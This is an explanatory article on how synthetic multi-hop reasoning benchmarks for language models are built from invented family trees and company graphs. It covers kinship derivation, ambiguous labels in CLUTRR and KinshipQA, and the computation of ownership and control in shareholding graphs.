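# Synthetic multi-hop reasoning benchmarks for language models: how family-tree and company-graph questions are built and what they can show

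## What multi-hop questions are and why researchers invent the facts

A multi-hop question can only be answered by combining two or more facts. "Who is the mother of Finn?" takes one fact. "Who is the brother of the mother of Finn?" takes two, because you have to identify Finn's mother before you can identify her brother. Researchers test language models on such questions because a model can hold each fact and still fail to combine them. Many of these benchmarks are about fictional people. A program invents a family or a company, writes its facts as sentences and computes the answers to questions about it.

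### The parts of a question

Take a family of seven. Ada and Ben are married and have two children, Cora and Dan. Cora and her husband Eli have a son, Finn, and Dan has a daughter, Gia. Each person is an *entity*. A *relation* is a labelled link between two entities, such as "mother of", and a single fact is a triple: (Finn, mother of, Cora) records that the mother of Finn is Cora. All the triples together form a *graph*, which one can draw as seven dots joined by labelled arrows. Jia, Pan and Ji (2026), in *Neural Structural Reasoner*, give the usual formal version: a knowledge graph is $G = (E, R, T)$, with a set of entities $E$, a set of relations $R$, and a set of triples $T \subseteq E \times R \times E$ that lists the facts. (Authors differ on which person comes first in the triple.)

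A *hop* is one step along a relation, and a k-hop question needs k such steps. The question about Finn's mother's brother has two:

Finn → mother of → Cora → brother of → Dan

Finn is the *anchor*, the entity from which the question starts. Cora is the *bridge entity*. Her name isn't in the question, but following the chain requires identifying her. The word "anchor" comes from work on database-style queries, where *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (2018) uses it for the input nodes. "Bridge entity" comes from *HotpotQA* (2018), a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles.

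Dan is the only correct answer here, but many questions have several, so it helps to think of the result as an *answer set*: all the entities that correctly answer the question in the given graph. *Query2box* (2020) defines the step that produces it. Write $A_r(v)$ for everything that relation $r$ reaches from entity $v$. One hop then turns a set of entities $S$ into

$$P_r(S) = \bigcup_{v \in S} A_r(v).$$

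Starting from {Finn}, "mother of" gives {Cora}, and "brother of" then gives {Dan}. Starting from {Ada}, "child of" gives {Cora, Dan}, and a second "child of" gives {Finn, Gia}, whose members are reached through different bridges. The set can also be empty. Gia presumably has a mother, but the graph doesn't include her, so "Who is the brother of the mother of Gia?" has no answer in this world. A relation is *single-valued* if it leads to at most one entity, as "mother of" does. A chain of only single-valued relations never has more than one answer.

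Company graphs have a different shape from family trees. For example, a company of 125 people might have a chief executive, 4 vice-presidents, 20 managers (5 under each vice-president) and 100 staff (5 under each manager). Everyone except the chief executive reports to exactly one person, which makes 124 "reports to" facts. Going up the hierarchy, each hop has only one answer, and three hops lead from any member of staff to the chief executive. Going down from the chief executive, the number of answers grows from 4 people at one hop to 20 at two hops and 100 at three. A question about this company can use the same relation for every hop, while a family question usually mixes relations.

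### Two forms of question, and the conditions of the test

The questions "Who is the uncle of Finn?" and "What is Dan to Finn?" depend on the same two facts. The first gives the relation, and the solver has to find the entity, here a person. The second gives both people, and the solver has to find the chain of facts that connects them, then reduce it to a one-word relation, which requires knowing that a mother's brother is an uncle. Direction also matters, since Dan is Finn's uncle and Finn is Dan's nephew.

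Whether a question asks for an entity or a relation also changes the number of possible answers. An entity question about the company has over a hundred, while a relation question has only a short list of labels. The kinship test in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026), built from 500 generated family graphs, has fifteen. In one of its problems, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is a parent of Eric, and the model must name Julia's relationship to Eric (aunt). *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the same form in training material, with questions such as "What is Emily to Daniel?"

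The number of hops a question takes depends on which facts the graph stores, so readers can't count the hops from the wording alone. Finding Finn's uncle takes one hop if the graph stores uncles directly, but two if it stores only parents and siblings.

Those facts may be in the prompt, the text that the model receives, as in the problem about Julia. In a *closed-book* test, the model has to recall them from training. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used closed-book prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the model must recall the bridge, Stevie Wonder.

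Researchers also choose whether to let the model show its working. With a *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can write "Finn's mother is Cora" and use that in the next step. In an *answer-only* test, the model must answer at once, which can be hard to enforce. Pashby switched off the models' dedicated reasoning channel and found that about 40% of the answers from two of them still ran to several lines. A rerun asked for a single relation, allowed 16 tokens (word fragments) and scored the whole response. Pashby notes that even a one-word answer excludes only visible working, not computation inside the network.

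### Why not ask about real people

A correct answer to a question about a real family or company is hard to interpret, because language models train on huge amounts of web text that may already contain the answer.

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multi-hop questions without the documents meant to supply the evidence. The model still matched the reference answer exactly on 41% of questions from *HotpotQA*, and on 35% and 27% in two other multi-hop collections, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue. With the documents, it scored 69% on *HotpotQA*, so it could reach more than half of that score without them.

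Memorised answers may not account for the whole 41%. A model might recall two separate facts and combine them, which is real multi-hop reasoning from memory, and *HotpotQA* includes yes/no questions that a guess can get right. The result shows that the model often didn't need the documents, but not how it answered without them. Fang and colleagues also reworded questions without changing their meaning. Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50% on 2WikiMQA, but Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%, so rewording seems to affect more than recall from memory.

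A model can also produce the final answer from memory without using the intermediate fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended bridge is 1984, the year of the Los Angeles Games. But Johansson's name and "United States" presumably appear together in a lot of text, and a model could produce the country from that association alone. It could also ignore Johansson and name a country often mentioned with the Olympics. Both are *shortcuts*, ways to reach the right answer without following the intended chain.

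Some shortcuts don't depend on memory. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that when graduate students tried a sample of *HotpotQA*'s bridge questions, only 27% needed more than one hop. Another 35% could be answered in one hop because the accompanying paragraphs included only weak *distractors*, which are true but unneeded material meant to mislead the reader. One question asked what government position was held by an actress from the film *Kiss and Tell*, and a reader could answer it without considering the film. In a search of all of Wikipedia, which has many actresses with government positions, the same question might well need both hops.

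Altering real facts is harder than it looks because changing one can contradict others. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also mean editing Beethoven's article to remove the possibility that the two met in 1787.

Inventing all the facts avoids the conflict and lets researchers compute the right answer. The program that made Finn's family can apply the two relations in turn and obtain {Dan}, without relying on a human annotator who might overlook a second uncle. Researchers can also control the difficulty by adding a hop while keeping the family the same size, or enlarging the family while keeping the number of hops the same, to find out which change lowers a model's accuracy more.

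Fresh instances are cheap too. With 125 names and the company's fixed hierarchy, the number of different companies is

$$\frac{125!}{4! \times (5!)^{24}} \approx 10^{158},$$

where the denominator removes reshufflings that leave everyone with the same superior and the same subordinates. Having memorised one of these companies is no help with the next. Practice on the *type* of puzzle is another matter, because every instance shares the same structure, and developers can generate training examples as easily as test questions.

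Questions about invented people still use real words such as "aunt" and "sibling", so a model can draw on what it has learned about those words. Pashby tested how much this matters by giving each of the 500 problems a second version, in which nonsense words with stated definitions replaced the basic relations ("wug" for siblings, say). In answer-only tests, Google's Gemma 4 26B got 96.8% of the ordinary versions and 70.2% of the nonsense ones right, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max got 98.4% and 93.0%. The nonsense prompts were also longer and required looking up definitions, so the drop does not measure the effect of vocabulary alone. When Gemma was allowed 512 tokens for reasoning, its scores rose to 99.8% and 98.6%. Familiar words therefore contributed to the answer-only scores, but Gemma rarely needed them when it had room to reason.

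### From Hinton's families to generators

Researchers used invented families to study neural networks long before they tested language models on them. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Geoffrey Hinton (1986) tested whether a neural network could find useful features of a domain without being told what they were. He drew two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Twelve relations connected the people within each tree: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Given a person and a relation, the network had to activate the output unit for every person who fitted. For Colin and "aunt", it had to activate two units, because Colin has two aunts.

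Descriptions of this dataset give its size as either 104 or 112. Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theseus in the Graph* that it has 104 combinations of person and relation, eight of which have two answers, making 112 separate facts. Those eight combine the two youngest members of each family with the relations "aunt" and "uncle".

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 combinations, in 1,500 passes, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in a second. Four items are very few, but they were not easy, because training had paired the person in each test item only with other answers, never with the correct one. Simple correlation between input and output would therefore have favoured a wrong answer. Inside the network, one unit separated English from Italian people, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family,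 although the input contained no such labels. However, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, reported that the network generalised poorly once more than four facts were missing from training.

In present-day terms, Hinton's test was closed-book and answer-only, with one-hop questions. Hernandez and colleagues later turned the same two families into a multi-hop dataset. One of its three-hop questions is "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?" Penelope's husband is Christopher, his son is Arthur, and Arthur's nephew is Colin.

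The bAbI tasks moved the facts into a text that the system had to read. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, describes a simulation like an old text adventure, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. A command such as "joe get football" changes the state of the simulated world, a simple grammar turns the command into an English sentence, and the program takes the correct answer from the resulting state. In the second of the twenty tasks, John is in the playground and has picked up the football, Bob has gone to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. The football is the anchor, John is the bridge, and the playground is the answer. The fact about Bob is a distractor.

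Weston and colleagues modelled the collection on software testing, with each task checking one skill as independently of the others as possible. They limited the vocabulary to about 150 words and the answers to single words or lists, so that each answer could be marked right or wrong. They claimed that any system capable of full text understanding should pass every task, but this does not rule out a system that passes them all and understands little. They also released the tasks in Hindi and with the English words shuffled into an unreadable code, because they thought a good learning method should do about equally well on all three versions. Pashby's nonsense words provide a similar test for models that already know English.

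The main difference between bAbI's setting and the present one is the prior knowledge of language models. The systems of 2015 could learn what they needed from training examples supplied with each task, whereas a language model has had most of its training before it is given the task. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), an early test of models of this kind, generated stories about hypothetical families with randomly drawn names. Gong and colleagues go further and generate a new fictional world for each evaluation, while *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses parallel worlds to separate reasoning from remembered knowledge.

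## Generating family trees and deriving kinship

A program that generates a family tree needs to record only a few facts: who each person's parents are, who married whom, and each person's sex. It can derive every other kin term from those. This is harder than it looks because combining two relations doesn't always determine a third.

### Growing the tree

To produce Finn's family, a generator could start with a founding couple, Ada and Ben, and draw a random number of children up to some maximum. Suppose it draws two and picks a sex for each. It then randomly selects which children marry. Their daughter Cora does, so the program creates Eli, a husband from outside the family, and repeats the steps to produce their child Finn. It stops after a fixed number of generations because families grow fast. If each couple has three children and every child marries an outsider, Ada and Ben have 27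 great-grandchildren.

Building the tree one generation at a time ensures that nobody is their own ancestor, but it doesn't ensure plausible ages. A more thorough generator also draws birth years and redraws them if, for example, a mother would have been eleven at her child's birth. The program takes each name from a list for that person's sex and should avoid repeats, because if two family members are named Finn, a question about "Finn" could refer to either.

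Real generators vary these steps. CLUTRR, a 2019 benchmark of short family stories by Sinha and colleagues, has adjustable settings for the maximum number of children and the probability of marriage, and it draws names from a list of 300. *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) simulates a population that grows from four people to 60–70 within 50 years. PhantomWiki uses an existing family-tree generator.

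### Counting steps up and down

Most blood relations can be described by two numbers, the steps up from one person to the nearest shared ancestor and the steps down from there to the other person. Gia is Finn's cousin because the path from him to her goes two steps up, through Cora to Ada, and two steps down, through Dan to Gia.

| Steps up | Steps down | Kin term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | parent | Cora, to Finn |
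| 2 | 0 | grandparent | Ada, to Finn |
| 1 | 1 | sibling | Dan, to Cora |
| 2 | 1 | uncle or aunt | Dan, to Finn |
| 1 | 2 | nephew or niece | Finn, to Dan |
| 2 | 2 | cousin | Gia, to Finn |
| 3 | 3 | second cousin | Gia's child, to Finn's child |

If both numbers are at least 2, the two people are cousins. The smaller number minus one gives the degree (first, second and so on), and the difference between the numbers gives how many times "removed" they are. A child of Finn's would be two up and three down from Gia, so the two would be first cousins once removed.

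To find the numbers, a program can list each person's ancestors with their distances and choose the shared ancestor with the smallest combined distance. Using a more distant ancestor could give the wrong relationship. Cora and Dan share grandparents, for example, but they aren't cousins because they also share parents. Sun and Kazakov's definition of second cousins includes the same condition, requiring that they share great-grandparents but not grandparents.

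A person's sex then determines whether the term is "uncle" or "aunt", and marriage adds a step sideways. One of Pashby's problems states that Adam and Kevin are married, that Iris is Kevin's parent and that Adam is male. The path from Iris goes down to Kevin and sideways to Adam, so Adam is her son-in-law. All four models Pashby tested answered correctly without written reasoning. When nonsense words replaced "married" and "parent", three of them answered "husband" and the other "brother-in-law". Adam is Kevin's husband, so those three had apparently given his relation to Kevin instead of Iris. Pashby warns against treating this single case as typical.

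### When two relations don't determine a third

Ben is the grandfather of both Finn and Gia, and Dan is Ben's son. Dan is Finn's uncle but Gia's father. So if all we know is that Ben is Finn's grandfather and Dan is Ben's son, we can't tell which of the two Dan is to Finn:

grandfather, then son → father or uncle

"Father's father's son" goes up two steps and down one, and it can mean either your father or his brother because the step down may lead back to your father. "Father's brother" also goes up two and down one, but it has only one reading because a man can't be his own brother. Chains that go down and then up can be ambiguous for a different reason. Your child's grandfather may be your father or your father-in-law, since the child has two parents.

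This problem affects only questions that ask for a relation. The question "Who is the son of the grandfather of Finn?" has the answer set {Dan} in this graph, whichever kin term applies to him.

A designer can deal with the problem by accepting only what must be true. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark called NoRA, where the correct answer is the set of relations that hold in every world consistent with the story. Dan is Finn's father in some of those worlds and his uncle in others, so the set would be empty. NoRA also has rules that eliminate possibilities. Anyone with a schoolmate is underage, and nobody underage is a parent, so if the story added that Dan had a schoolmate, he couldn't be Finn's father, which would leave "uncle".

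CLUTRR's published list has 16 rules, each of which joins two relations into one. For example, a parent's sibling is an uncle or aunt, and a sibling's child is a nephew or niece. Sinha and colleagues chose to leave out awkward combinations, such as a grandparent's child. The list is short partly because the rules ignore sex until the final step. By comparison, *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) uses 92 handwritten rules for the same benchmark.

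Several of the 16 rules don't hold in every family. Under two of them, a spouse's child counts as one's own child and a spouse's grandchild as one's own grandchild, which is wrong for stepchildren and step-grandchildren. Under another two, a child's grandparent counts as one's own parent and a child's uncle or aunt as one's own sibling, but these relatives may be in-laws.

As a result, the answer can depend on the order in which a solver applies the rules. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) lists several CLUTRR stories with more than one valid answer. In one, Nicholas's wife is Hessie, Hessie's daughter is Maymie, and Maymie has a grandfather (named Elizabeth in the story). The solver must say how this grandfather is related to Nicholas.

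- Starting from Nicholas, his wife's daughter is his daughter, and his daughter's grandfather is his father.
- Starting from the other end, Hessie's daughter's grandfather is Hessie's father, and a wife's father is a father-in-law.

Both derivations follow the rules, and both answers are possible in real life. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports nine short test stories for which CLUTRR's rules produce two different relations, presumably for similar reasons.

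Removing every doubtful question from CLUTRR would leave few questions and no long chains. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) identifies 2,307 CLUTRR questions that avoid four step-family and in-law combinations. Only 330 of them also avoid the assumption that two children of the same parent are full siblings, and all 330 are chains of two facts. Anyone building a test of long chains therefore has to assume something about the family or state more facts about it.

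### CLUTRR: learning the rules from stories

CLUTRR tests whether a system can learn kinship rules from example stories and apply them to new families. The generator creates a family with basic links such as parent and child, then applies the 16 rules repeatedly until they produce no new relations. It picks one relation as the target and replaces it with two relations that imply it. It then replaces one of those with two that imply it, and repeats this step until it has k facts. The story includes those k facts but not the target.

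*Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) reproduces a complete two-fact item. Dorothy and her brother Michael go to get ice cream, and Michael is the proud father of Donald. The question is how Dorothy is related to Donald. The stored chain is "father, sister" and the answer is "aunt". Michael is described as Dorothy's brother, so the solver has to reverse that relation and use the word "her" to infer that Dorothy is his sister.

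Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk turned sets of facts into short stories, with instructions not to mention the implied relation. Other workers reviewed the stories, and 79% passed. The collection had 6,016 of these stories, covering chains of one to three facts, and the program joined them to make longer ones. The system under test received the two names and chose a relation from a fixed list. Sinha and colleagues avoided a worded question because its phrasing might give away the answer.

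CLUTRR adds three kinds of distractors to the chain of family relations needed to answer a question. "Irrelevant" facts branch off from one end of the chain, "disconnected" facts are about people who aren't on it, and "supporting" facts provide a second, longer route between people on the chain.

In the main experiment, systems trained on chains of two and three facts, or of two to four, and were then tested on chains of up to ten. The test stories used paraphrases absent from training, and some used new combinations of the rules. Sinha and colleagues compared text systems, which read the stories, with a graph attention network, which received the underlying graph directly. Every system became less accurate as the chains grew longer. On short stories without distractors, the graph network scored 1.00. The best text system, which added a small trainable network to the language model BERT,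 scored 0.67, and BERT alone scored 0.37.

Most of the gap between the text systems and the graph network seems to have come from reading the stories rather than reasoning about them. When training and test stories shared the same paraphrases, the text systems became competitive with the graph network. Replacing the crowd-written stories with simple template sentences had a similar effect. In a set of tests with distractors, the four text systems that didn't use BERT averaged between 0.46 and 0.53 on the crowd-written stories. With templates they averaged between 0.82 and 0.84, against 0.82 for the graph network.

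After training on clean stories, the graph network's accuracy fell to 0.24 when the test stories included supporting facts, which create loops in the graph. Training on such stories raised it to 0.98. One text system improved from 0.58 to 0.76 when supporting facts appeared. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences gave clues, such as a character's sex.

People found the task hard when they rushed. Crowd workers averaged 83 seconds per puzzle and solved 85% of puzzles with two facts but only 41% of those with six. Trained evaluators with pen, paper and unlimited time averaged about six minutes and solved every puzzle.

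Some of CLUTRR's difficulty comes from errors in the data. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) describes a system in which GPT-3 extracted the facts and a logic program combined them. It scored 68.5% on the original version's clean stories and 97% after the data was regenerated with corrected code. In the new version, 16 of 400 items across all the distractor conditions were still faulty. In one, Bruno was labeled as Maryann's uncle but described as her son in a distractor sentence.

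Researchers still use CLUTRR. For instance, *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on it. In a later revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 about a thousand stories with chains of two to ten facts. It got 73% right at medium reasoning effort and 29% at minimal effort. The reasoning module in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, given the graphs of a similar test set, got 1,039 of 1,048 right, and its nine errors were on the stories with two derivable answers. Accuracy is therefore still lower on stories than on graphs. However, GPT-5's 27% error rate at medium effort can't be attributed entirely to the model, because Zhang and colleagues also found incorrect and incomplete labels, and they don't say how many.

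Even a perfect score on CLUTRR would cover only one kind of reasoning. Every CLUTRR rule joins two links that share a person, so a solver can always find one path between the two people in the question and shorten it step by step. Das and colleagues built NoRA partly to include questions that can't be solved this way. In one of its stories, showing that Ann is Todd's *maternal* aunt depends on facts about Wes, who isn't on any path between them. When they gave all the rules to o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, it was nearly perfect on questions where everything it needed lay on the path. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a question needed three facts from off the path, and it failed every question of that kind that took seven inference steps.

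### KinshipQA: families under different marriage rules

CLUTRR assumes English kin terms. Sun and Kazakov's benchmark, KinshipQA, covers seven kinship systems under their traditional anthropological names. The systems differ in who may marry whom and in what relatives call each other.

Suppose Finn and Gia want to marry. They are *cross-cousins*, because the parents who link them, Cora and Dan, are sister and brother. The Iroquois rules in KinshipQA allow this marriage, and it is the preferred kind under the Dravidian rules. If the linking parents had been two sisters, Finn and Gia would be *parallel cousins*, and the Iroquois rules would forbid the match. The rules for the Eskimo system, which is closest to English usage, prohibit only marriage between siblings. Crow and Omaha rules depend on clans, which are traced through the mother in Crow and the father in Omaha.

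A simulator can satisfy such rules by checking each proposed couple before marrying them. For cousins, it finds the nearest shared ancestors and compares the sexes of the linking parents. For clans, it gives each child the label of the relevant parent and compares the couple's labels. Sun and Kazakov describe the constraints but not the matching procedure. Cousin marriage complicates the up-and-down scheme because two people can then be related in more than one way. If Finn married Gia, Dan would be both his uncle and his father-in-law.

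Kinship terms vary even more. Gia is the daughter of Finn's mother's brother, so in English she is his cousin. The Hawaiian system classifies her as his sister. The Omaha system classifies her as a kind of mother, because it moves the children of a mother's brother up a generation. In the Crow system, Finn is a "father" to Gia because he is her father's sister's son.

From these families, Sun and Kazakov generated 3,134 questions needing one to four hops:

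- 350 ask for a stated fact, such as someone's father.
- 1,050 follow a chain of biological relations, such as "paternal uncle".
- 700 involve counting, filtering or comparing ages.
- 1,034 use the terms of a particular kinship system, for example by asking for someone's "classificatory mothers" (women whom the system counts as mothers).

A database query computes each answer, and a template turns the facts into sentences. The prompt includes only the facts that the question needs, with no distractors. Six models answered the questions without being shown examples. An answer counted only if it matched exactly, and 44% of questions required listing several people.

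| Model | Eskimo and Sudanese (%) | Other five systems (%) | Biological chains (%) | Cultural terms, other five systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.2 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9 | 84.5 | 98.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.7 | 83.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.3 | 77.3 | 93.9 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.8 | 81.2 | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.1 | 75.1 | 88.7 | 47.3 |

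The six models average 94.3% on the Eskimo and Sudanese systems, which keep biological categories, and 81.0% on the other five. Sun and Kazakov's headline figures of 96.0% and 81.8% match the averages for only the three open-weight models.

The paper concludes that accuracy falls as chains get longer, but its figures don't show a steady fall. For the Eskimo and Sudanese systems, accuracy from one to four hops was 93.0%, 98.8%, 97.6% and 86.7%. For the other five systems, it was 87.2%, 83.6%, 68.5% and 86.1%. Differences in question type between hop counts probably explain much of this unevenness. Three-hop questions involve cultural terms more often than four-hop questions do, and the one-hop group includes counting questions.

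A clearer comparison uses only the questions about cultural terms. In the five non-English-like systems, accuracy was 90.0% when the cultural category agreed with the biological one and 66.4% when it didn't. Omaha had the largest drop, from 91.7% to 51.9%. These drops may partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge of anthropology. The published prompt has places for the family facts and the question but no separate place for the rules of the system, so a model that had never learned the Omaha rules could fail even if it followed the chain correctly. Sun and Kazakov, however, report that models stated the rules correctly and then failed to apply them.

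Some of the errors were clearly failures to follow a chain of relations. When asked for the grandchildren of Lisa's paternal uncle, one model stopped one hop short and listed the uncle's children. Whether other answers are errors depends on how one reads the question. For example, a model asked for Samantha's classificatory mothers in the Crow system named both her mother and her mother's sister. This was marked wrong because the reference answer includes only the sister.

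### What the invented families leave out

Most of these generators give every child two parents who stay together, unlike real families, which can include half-siblings, remarriages and adoptions. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they oversimplified kinship and gender roles to keep the data manageable.

An unrealistic family tree does little harm when a question asks for a person and the prompt states the links. If the prompt says that Cora is Finn's mother and Dan is her brother, Dan is the right answer to "Who is Finn's mother's brother?", however unrealistic the rest of the family is. It does more harm when a question asks for a relation that the story leaves open. A model that considers stepfamilies may then answer "father-in-law" where the label is "father", and be marked wrong for an answer the story allows. This matters most when scores are close to perfect, because a few bad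 labels can outnumber a strong model's real mistakes.

Generators could easily include families with half-siblings, adoption and remarriage. A program that stores both of a person's parents can define full siblings as sharing two parents and half-siblings as sharing one, and it can record adoption as a separate relation. Remarriage would also change the answer sets, because "wife of" has a single answer only if each man marries once or the question specifies a date.

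Covering several languages is harder because their kinship terms differ. Bulgarian has a word, *dever*, for a husband's brother but no single word for "sibling". Chinese has separate terms for a father's brother and a mother's brother, and the choice of term can also depend on age. Zhang and colleagues count more than 500 Chinese kinship titles, against 24 relations in CLUTRR. They judged it nearly impossible to write rules for that many titles and left rule-based solvers out of their Chinese test, which has 73 questions that annotators compiled by hand. GPT-4o got 67% of these right without examples, compared with 46% on CLUTRR. The two sets are too different for a direct comparison, but a larger vocabulary evidently doesn't guarantee a harder test.

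## Generating company graphs: reporting lines, ownership and control

A corporate graph can be a reporting tree (who works under whom), an organisation graph (which adds departments, sites and projects) or a shareholding graph (who owns shares in which companies). A generator needs different rules for each. Shareholding graphs also allow questions that cannot be answered by following a single chain of relations.

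| Graph | Typical relations | Single-valued relations | What the generator must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tree | reports to, manages | reports to | One person at the top, one manager for everyone else, no cycles |
| Organisation graph | works in, based at, works on, head of, part of | works in, based at | The right type of entity at each end of a link, one head per department |
| Shareholding graph | owns a share of, controls | has as majority shareholder | Recorded shares in a company sum to at most 100% |

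### Reporting lines and departments

A simple way to generate a reporting tree is to list the employees, make the first one chief executive, and give each of the others a random manager from higher up the list. Every step from employee to manager then moves up the list, so every chain ends at the chief executive and nobody can be their own boss's boss. If the program chose managers from anywhere in the list, Omar could report to Lena and Lena to Omar.

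The shape of the tree limits how many hops a question can have. If every manager has five direct reports, a company with six full levels below the chief executive has 19,531 people. A designer who wants six-hop questions about a smaller company can give managers fewer reports, or write questions that go up the tree and then down. In real companies, some employees have two bosses, such as a department head and a project leader. A generator can include them, but asking whom an employee reports to may then have two correct answers.

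An organisation graph has several types of entity, so the program must check that people work in departments and not the other way round. The graph also needs job titles, which *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out investigations, specifies in a settings file. The file describes an invented healthcare company with 300 employees. It puts 30% of them in clinical operations and gives each job title there a weight, such as 0.20 for attending physicians and 0.01 for the chief medical officer. Weights like these suit common jobs better than unique ones. A program that drew 90 clinical titles independently would produce no chief medical officer about 40% of the time, and two or more about 23% of the time. It is safer to fill the one-person jobs first and then draw the rest at random.

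A language model can also generate the company. *OSynth* (2026), a test of how well systems understand meetings, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce an organisation chart with named people, their seniority and their projects. *WinSyn* (2026) expands a short seed document into a workplace with more than twenty employees and a graph of which tasks depend on which. That graph stays hidden and serves as the source of truth for the questions. A language model can supply more plausible detail than a list of weights, but a program should still check its chart for cycles and missing managers.

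Some apparent errors are harmless if the question is precise. In a real company, Ines could work in the design department, which Lena heads, but report to Omar. "Who is Ines's boss?" and "Who is the head of Ines's department?" would then have different answers, and a template that treats them as the same question will mark a correct answer wrong.

These three benchmarks are about investigations, meetings and project work. None of them seems to be a company version of CLUTRR or KinshipQA, which would have an invented reporting tree or shareholding graph and a controlled number of hops. Work of that kind appears to be much less common for companies than for families, and much of the research on company graphs starts from real records instead.

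### How companies differ from families

A company has fewer people at each level up, unlike a family tree, where a person has two parents and four grandparents. In the company of 125 described earlier, the answer to every question that goes three hops up from a member of staff is the chief executive, so a model can guess it without following the chain.

Job relations also have few standard names for combinations. English has "aunt" for a parent's sister, but no ordinary word for the head of your boss's department. Questions like "What is Dan to Finn?" therefore rarely have a company equivalent, and most company questions ask for an entity. This avoids the disputes over labels that affected CLUTRR, but it also means there is no shared table of combinations that a company benchmark could test.

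Companies' rules for combining relations vary. Suppose Ines works on the login module, which is part of the Atlas project. One company might count her as working on Atlas, while another might count only people formally assigned to it. English speakers mostly agree on what an uncle is, but a model can't tell from general knowledge whether Ines works on Atlas. The prompt has to state the rule, or the model has to infer it from other facts.

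### Ownership and control

Each link in a shareholding graph has a number $w(x, y)$, the fraction of company $y$ that $x$ owns directly. The recorded fractions for one company may sum to less than 100% if the graph leaves out small shareholders, but they can't sum to more. A generator can stay within this limit by cutting 100% into random pieces and giving each piece to a different owner. It can prevent circular ownership by choosing each company's owners from higher up the same list as before.

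Suppose a person, P, owns 60% of company A and 60% of company B, and A and B each own 30% of company C.

P → 60% → A → 30% → C

P → 60% → B → 30% → C

If C pays out €100 in dividends, A and B receive €30 each. If they pass it all on, P receives 60% of each amount, or €36 in total. P's economic share of C, known as *integrated ownership*, is therefore

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.36.$$

In a graph without cycles, the general rule is to multiply the fractions along each path from owner $s$ to company $t$ and add up the results:

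$$O(s,t) = \sum_{p \in \text{paths}(s,t)} \; \prod_{(x,y) \in p} w(x,y).$$

Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs*, extend this sum to graphs with cycles, where a path can go round a loop any number of times. The smallest loop is a company that owns some of its own shares. If P owns 80% of such a company and the company owns the other 20%, P's share is

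$$0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + \dots = \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.2} = 1.$$

This makes sense because no other outside owner can receive the money. Bellomarini and colleagues studied a graph of about 7 million Italian people and companies and found almost 3,000 companies that owned part of themselves. The largest group linked by circular ownership had only 13 members. A generator that forbids cycles therefore leaves out a real but fairly rare form of ownership. It is also likely to miss extreme cases, such as the Italian company with more than 3,000 recorded shareholders.

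Control depends on votes, not dividends. By the definition that Bellomarini and colleagues use, $x$ controls a company if $x$ directly owns more than half of it, or if the companies that $x$ controls jointly own more than half, counting $x$'s own shares if there are any. The definition is recursive, because it uses control to define control. One can also write it as a set. Let $K(x)$ be the smallest set that contains $x$ and also contains every company $y$ for which

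$$\sum_{z \in K(x)} w(z, y) > 0.5.$$

To find what P controls, a program starts with the set {P}. P owns 60% of A and 60% of B, so the program adds both. A and B each own 30% of C, so the set now owns 60% of C and the program adds C as well. P therefore controls C with an economic share of only 36%. The program counts each 30% stake in full, rather than multiplying it by 60%, because someone who controls a company decides how it casts all of its votes.

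Following only one path gives the wrong answer. P controls both A and B, but each owns only 30% of C and neither controls it alone. The solver has to follow both paths and add the two stakes in C. In CLUTRR, by contrast, a single path is always enough. The number of hops is also a poor guide to difficulty here, since each path has two hops but the answer depends on four facts.

A large economic share doesn't guarantee control either. Suppose instead that P owns 40% of C directly and 40% of A, that A owns the other 60% of C, and that Q owns the other 60% of A. P's economic share of C is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 64%. Q's is only 36%, but Q controls C because it owns a majority of A, which owns a majority of C.

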